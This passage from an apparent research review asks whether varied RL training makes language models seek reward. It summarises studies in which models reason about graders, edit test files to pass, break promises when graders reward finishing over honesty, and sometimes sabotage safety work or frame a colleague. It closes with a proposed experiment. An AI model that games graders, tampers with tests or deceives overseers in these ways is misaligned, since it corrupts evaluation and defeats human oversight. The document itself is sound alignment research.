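This could miss a proxy goal. A hint about how to reach the cheese may not help an agent that is heading for the corner on purpose, so the environment would look unsolvable. A hint that names the right goal might reveal the problem, but only if the agent acts on the hint. The study compares methods by reasoning benchmark scores, which do not show whether this happens.

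A similar difficulty arises if designers treat regret as interchangeable with learnability, which favours levels an agent solves about half the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the two as serving the same purpose in building environments. That may be true for capability, but the two scores diverge when an agent is committed to a proxy goal.

No study seems to have measured how a regret-seeking adversary affects an agent's goals when the tasks vary as well as the levels. Researchers could train two groups of agents on the same range of tasks, one on random pairs of task and level and the other on high-regret pairs, until both groups were equally capable. They could then test the agents where an object has moved from its usual place, to expose any leftover proxy goal, and where the instruction and the score conflict, to see which one the agents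 pursue.

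## What language-model experiments show about general goal pursuit

Language models can reason about how they are scored, because their training text includes a great deal about how developers train and grade models. The mice in the maze experiments had no information about how their score worked. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that varied tasks strengthen reward-seeking under some conditions, and language models are a natural place to look for this effect.

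### What would count as evidence

To show that diversity causes reward-seeking, an experiment would have to change the variety of training environments while keeping the amount of training, the quality of the reward and the starting model fixed, because each of these could raise reward-seeking by itself. Longer training gives more opportunities to reinforce whatever earns reward, faulty graders give extra reward to a model that thinks about them, and some models reason about graders before training begins.

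The experiment would also have to measure whether the model still pursues proxy goals and whether it seeks reward, since success rates reveal neither.

*RLVE* (2025) comes close to the right comparison. In it, researchers trained four language models on smaller and larger collections of environments with automatically checked problems, keeping the setup otherwise identical. They then tested the models on 50 environments left out of training. Larger collections consistently gave better results, and adding more data was not a substitute. But the tests measured reasoning ability, which could improve whether a model follows instructions or seeks reward.

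*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) also treats the number of environments as something to scale up. In one comparison, a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The two training sets differed in the source of their problems as well as their variety, and this comparison too measured only capability.

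Studies of models' motives measure reward-seeking or related behaviour, but they don't vary the diversity of training in a controlled way.

### Reasoning about graders during training

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, taken before any safety training.

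The researchers looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. In one test, the model is under pressure to falsify a log. It is metagaming if it thinks about how a program will score its answer, but not if it thinks about the consequences for the company in the story.

In an earlier study of scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) found that o3's output sometimes included remarks that a situation looked like a test of alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that these remarks appeared in 2% of samples from alignment tests early in the training run and in 20.6% by the end, although the run included no alignment environments. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in both alignment and capability tests. One transcript includes the line "we only care about grade for this conversation".

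In the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. Incentives also mattered. Reasoning about being evaluated increased substantially over training when the researchers told the model that a high score on a test would block its deployment, but not when they said that a low score would block it.

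However, a model can reason more about a grader without acting more to please it. In a test where the model had to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight as the run went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

A model's written reasoning can also be an unreliable guide to its motives. Between the end of the capabilities run and the release of o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. In a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

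OpenAI did this study on its own model, and outsiders could not easily have done it because they lack access to the checkpoints. Reasoning about graders became more common as training continued, but the study does not show whether the same amount of training on fewer kinds of task would have produced less of this reasoning.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct way to measure reward-seeking is to change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to checkpoints from the same o3 run.

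The simplest approach is to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. However, models can also recognize such a setup as a test. One chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward this choice.

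The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented the new belief as fact. The documents described only what people or graders preferred and never showed an AI model acting on those preferences.

Even then, a change in behaviour could be ambiguous. Suppose the documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, to ordinary loops. A model that starts using comprehensions may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. To separate these explanations, the researchers made two copies of each model:

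- Copy 1 learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
- Copy 2 learned that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of answers in which the two copies use comprehensions, then

grader gap = R₁ − R₂.

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. To average results across different style choices, the researchers used log-odds instead:

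log-odds gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

This gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where the raw percentages have little room to move.

The researchers tested three style choices. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, using 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints in 14 coding environments. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late training against all three alternatives. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, so the trend is unlikely to come from later checkpoints simply responding more strongly to the documents. The size of the increase varied between tests, and it was clear in short Python tasks, for example, but uncertain for some pairings in longer coding exercises.

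### When the grader rewards dishonesty

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
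|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it trained on the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it less honest. The opposite documents had a larger effect, reducing the rate to 9% even though they described leadership as preferring task completion. The model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The log test showed a similar pattern.

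To check their method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified all three targets in short Python tasks. In the other three tests, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly preferred the grader. They attribute this error to the original model's preference for the grader, which training had reduced but not removed.

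The method measures reward-seeking more directly than reading a model's written reasoning does, but it doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks.

Like the work on metagaming, the study compares checkpoints with more and less training, which limits it as evidence about diversity. Højmark and colleagues argue that a wider range of training situations may fail to remove reward-seeking, which agrees with the limits of the regret guarantee, but their experiments do not test this.

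Anthropic has published related findings about its own models. In Claude Fable 5, researchers detected unspoken reasoning about graders from the model's internal activity, and this reasoning increased over training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This suggests that the model was using information about the grader, but it does not show whether the variety of training environments was responsible.

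### Whether exploits carry over to other tasks

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. It can come from reward-seeking or from a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests in a program. The argument that diversity favours reward-seeking holds only if something more general than such habits carries over between tasks.

Højmark and colleagues looked for this in two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained. Both had learned to edit the files containing the tests for their programs. The researchers measured how far the models followed a grader's preference about comprehensions, which was unrelated to editing test files. The average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI.

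This suggests that learning to exploit tests can strengthen a broader tendency to please graders. But the experiment only compared models with and without the extra reinforcement learning. Training a third group in the same way, but with tests that could not be exploited, would show how much of the increase came from the faulty reward.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines exploits in four specially built games. Each has a different weakness. A model can gain reward by

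- appearing safe only in situations that look like tests,
- copying text to do better on an automatic measure of quality,
- changing a score that the environment has left exposed, or
- claiming too much confidence in its own answers.

Models often learned to exploit these weaknesses without being told to, and sometimes their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. Developers who tracked only ordinary performance could therefore miss the problem.

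The exploits carried over to other tasks "in structured but limited ways". Other models also learned them when trained on the outputs of a model that used them. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning lasted longer than those learned from another model's outputs. Limited transfer fits a collection of related habits better than a single motive that applies everywhere, although a weak general motive could also produce it.

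It is also unclear how far reward hacking spreads beyond code, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) leaves the question open. The paper describes a simpler environment in which a model can either solve arithmetic puzzles or edit the file that tests its answers. Some models that could solve the puzzles stopped doing so and edited the file instead. The study covers only this kind of exploit.

### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

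Anthropic reported a much wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Its researchers told a model about possible exploits and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage AI safety work, at about the same point in training as it learned to exploit the tests. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

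Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, and programming problems with three known exploits. In one version, the prompt described the exploits but asked the model not to use them. In another, the model learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents.

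All four models learned to exploit the tests when the prompt described how, and both Olmo models did so after training on the documents. Broader misalignment was much less consistent. Among the document-trained runs that learned to hack, misaligned behaviour averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across six evaluations. Most of the 12.8% came from one evaluation, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 65% of the time.

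Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the exploits disabled. This comparison changes the quality of the reward while keeping the starting model and the amount of training fixed. Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned with the exploits than without them. The effect was less certain for the smaller Olmo model, because its comparison run had also become slightly misaligned. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found in its experiment.

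A later experiment left out both the documents and the descriptions of exploits. Researchers used only reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments. Many of the exploits depended on the problem, so the models could not simply memorize them. The models learned to hack and tried to hack in some environments that differed from those in training. But the training produced essentially no misalignment on the six tests Anthropic had used.

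The models did not seem to have a strong general drive for reward either. In unfamiliar environments, they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even when looking further would have earned more reward. The researchers' best guess was that the models had learned a varied set of tricks and a mild preference for using them. This resembles the kludges that Redwood Research describes, and it suggests that varied training can add local skills without producing a single motive. However, almost all the environments involved software, so the training may not have been varied enough to favour anything more general.

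*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, tested versions of the company's GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to hack. Neither model gave misaligned answers on the study's main test, but GPT-4o became more deceptive on all three deception tests, and o3-mini on two of them.

These differences do not show what diversity does, because the experiments also differed in their models, exploits and training methods. The documents may have linked reward hacking to bad character in some models but not in others. A model trained on a few exploits that always work might also be more likely to see itself as a cheater, while one trained on many different exploits might be more likely to learn separate tricks. If so, variety would protect against emergent misalignment, but no one has tested this by changing only the number of exploits.

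### Varied safety training as a remedy

Anthropic's study also provides evidence that varied training can correct misalignment. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model acts through software tools. More varied safety training was effective, perhaps for much the same reason as moving the coin in CoinRun: agentic situations show whether a model behaves well everywhere or only in chats.

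This is good evidence that breadth helps, but the study did not show that the model had stopped pursuing a high score. A model still pursuing reward could also have improved by learning what the graders of agentic tasks reward. Anthropic also reported success with two other remedies, preventing the hacking and inoculation prompting, so developers need not rely on breadth alone.

### What training rewards can matter more than its breadth

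Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI provide unusually well-controlled evidence. Conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty made up only 5% of their model's training.

Another model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests over a comparison model that had only standard training. Rewarding the beneficial traits led to significant improvement on seven of the ten. Both models trained on equally varied conversations, so the difference came from what the training rewarded.

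When the added conversations were only about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 rose by 11.3 percentage points. In one test of whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better).

The researchers had also trained a model on conversations from twelve domains, and its scores improved by an average of 9.1 points across 53 tests. The two averages cover different tests, so they don't show that training on one domain works better than training on twelve. Comparing both models on the same tests would come closer to measuring the effect of training on more domains, provided that the conversations were otherwise alike.

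More frequent refusals could explain some of the improvement, since the model trained on all twelve domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. But on questions that neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also improved on 14 of 16 tests based on real user data, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to recognize artificial tests.

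The researchers did not measure whether the model followed its grader when the grader's criteria conflicted with what the developers wanted. The contrastive method could test this. The model's grader gap should shrink in the promise test if rewarding honesty had made it value honesty, but could stay large if it had only learned that graders tend to reward honesty.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of environment diversity on reward-seeking, and no other published study seems to. Researchers could measure it with existing methods by combining the controlled training comparison in *RLVE* with the contrastive measure of reward-seeking and a test for proxy goals.

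Researchers could start with one language model and train four groups of copies on 80,000 attempts each. Varying tasks and levels separately would show which kind of diversity matters. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the last two columns show the expected results if both claims about diversity are right.

| Tasks | Levels per task | Attempts per level | Proxy goals | Reward-seeking |
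|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 400 | Survive | Lowest |
| 10 | 400 | 20 | Mostly disappear | About as low |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | Often survive | Higher |
| 200 | 400 | 1 | Mostly disappear | Higher |

The two middle groups both have 4,000 levels, with the same number of attempts at each. If the group with 200 tasks had a larger grader gap, having more levels could not explain it.

To create a proxy goal, the researchers could plant a misleading cue in every task. In a programming task, for instance, the faulty file might be the one edited most recently. The cue would be right in every level for the groups with 20 levels per task, but wrong in a tenth of the levels for the groups with 400. After training, the researchers would test all the models on new levels where the cue was wrong. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues, they should measure success at both the true goal and the proxy.

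If every grader is accurate, a model that seeks reward may score no higher than one that follows instructions, and diversity may have no effect. The researchers should therefore run the experiment once with accurate graders and once with graders that a model can exploit in, say, 5% of attempts. The share of exploitable attempts and the extra reward for exploiting them must be the same in all four groups. Otherwise, adding tasks could also increase the reward from cheating.

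The starting model should already reason about its grader occasionally, as the toy model requires. The researchers would measure its grader gap before training and at several checkpoints. Groups with more variety may learn more slowly, so it would help to compare the models both after the same amount of training and at the same success rate.

This experiment would be large but probably practical with small models. Five runs for each group, each with a different selection of tasks, would produce 20 models trained with accurate graders and 20 trained with exploitable ones. Measuring three style choices in both directions, for one pair that includes the grader and one that does not, would require 12 fine-tuned copies of each model, or 480 in total. Højmark and colleagues made 144 copies for their main analysis of o3.

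If the grader gap did not grow with the number of tasks, the researchers would still need to check that the measurement had worked. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents many times before getting reliable results, and they warn that a small gap in a new model could come from a poor setup. As a check, the researchers could train a few models from each group to please the grader and confirm that the method finds a large gap in all of them.
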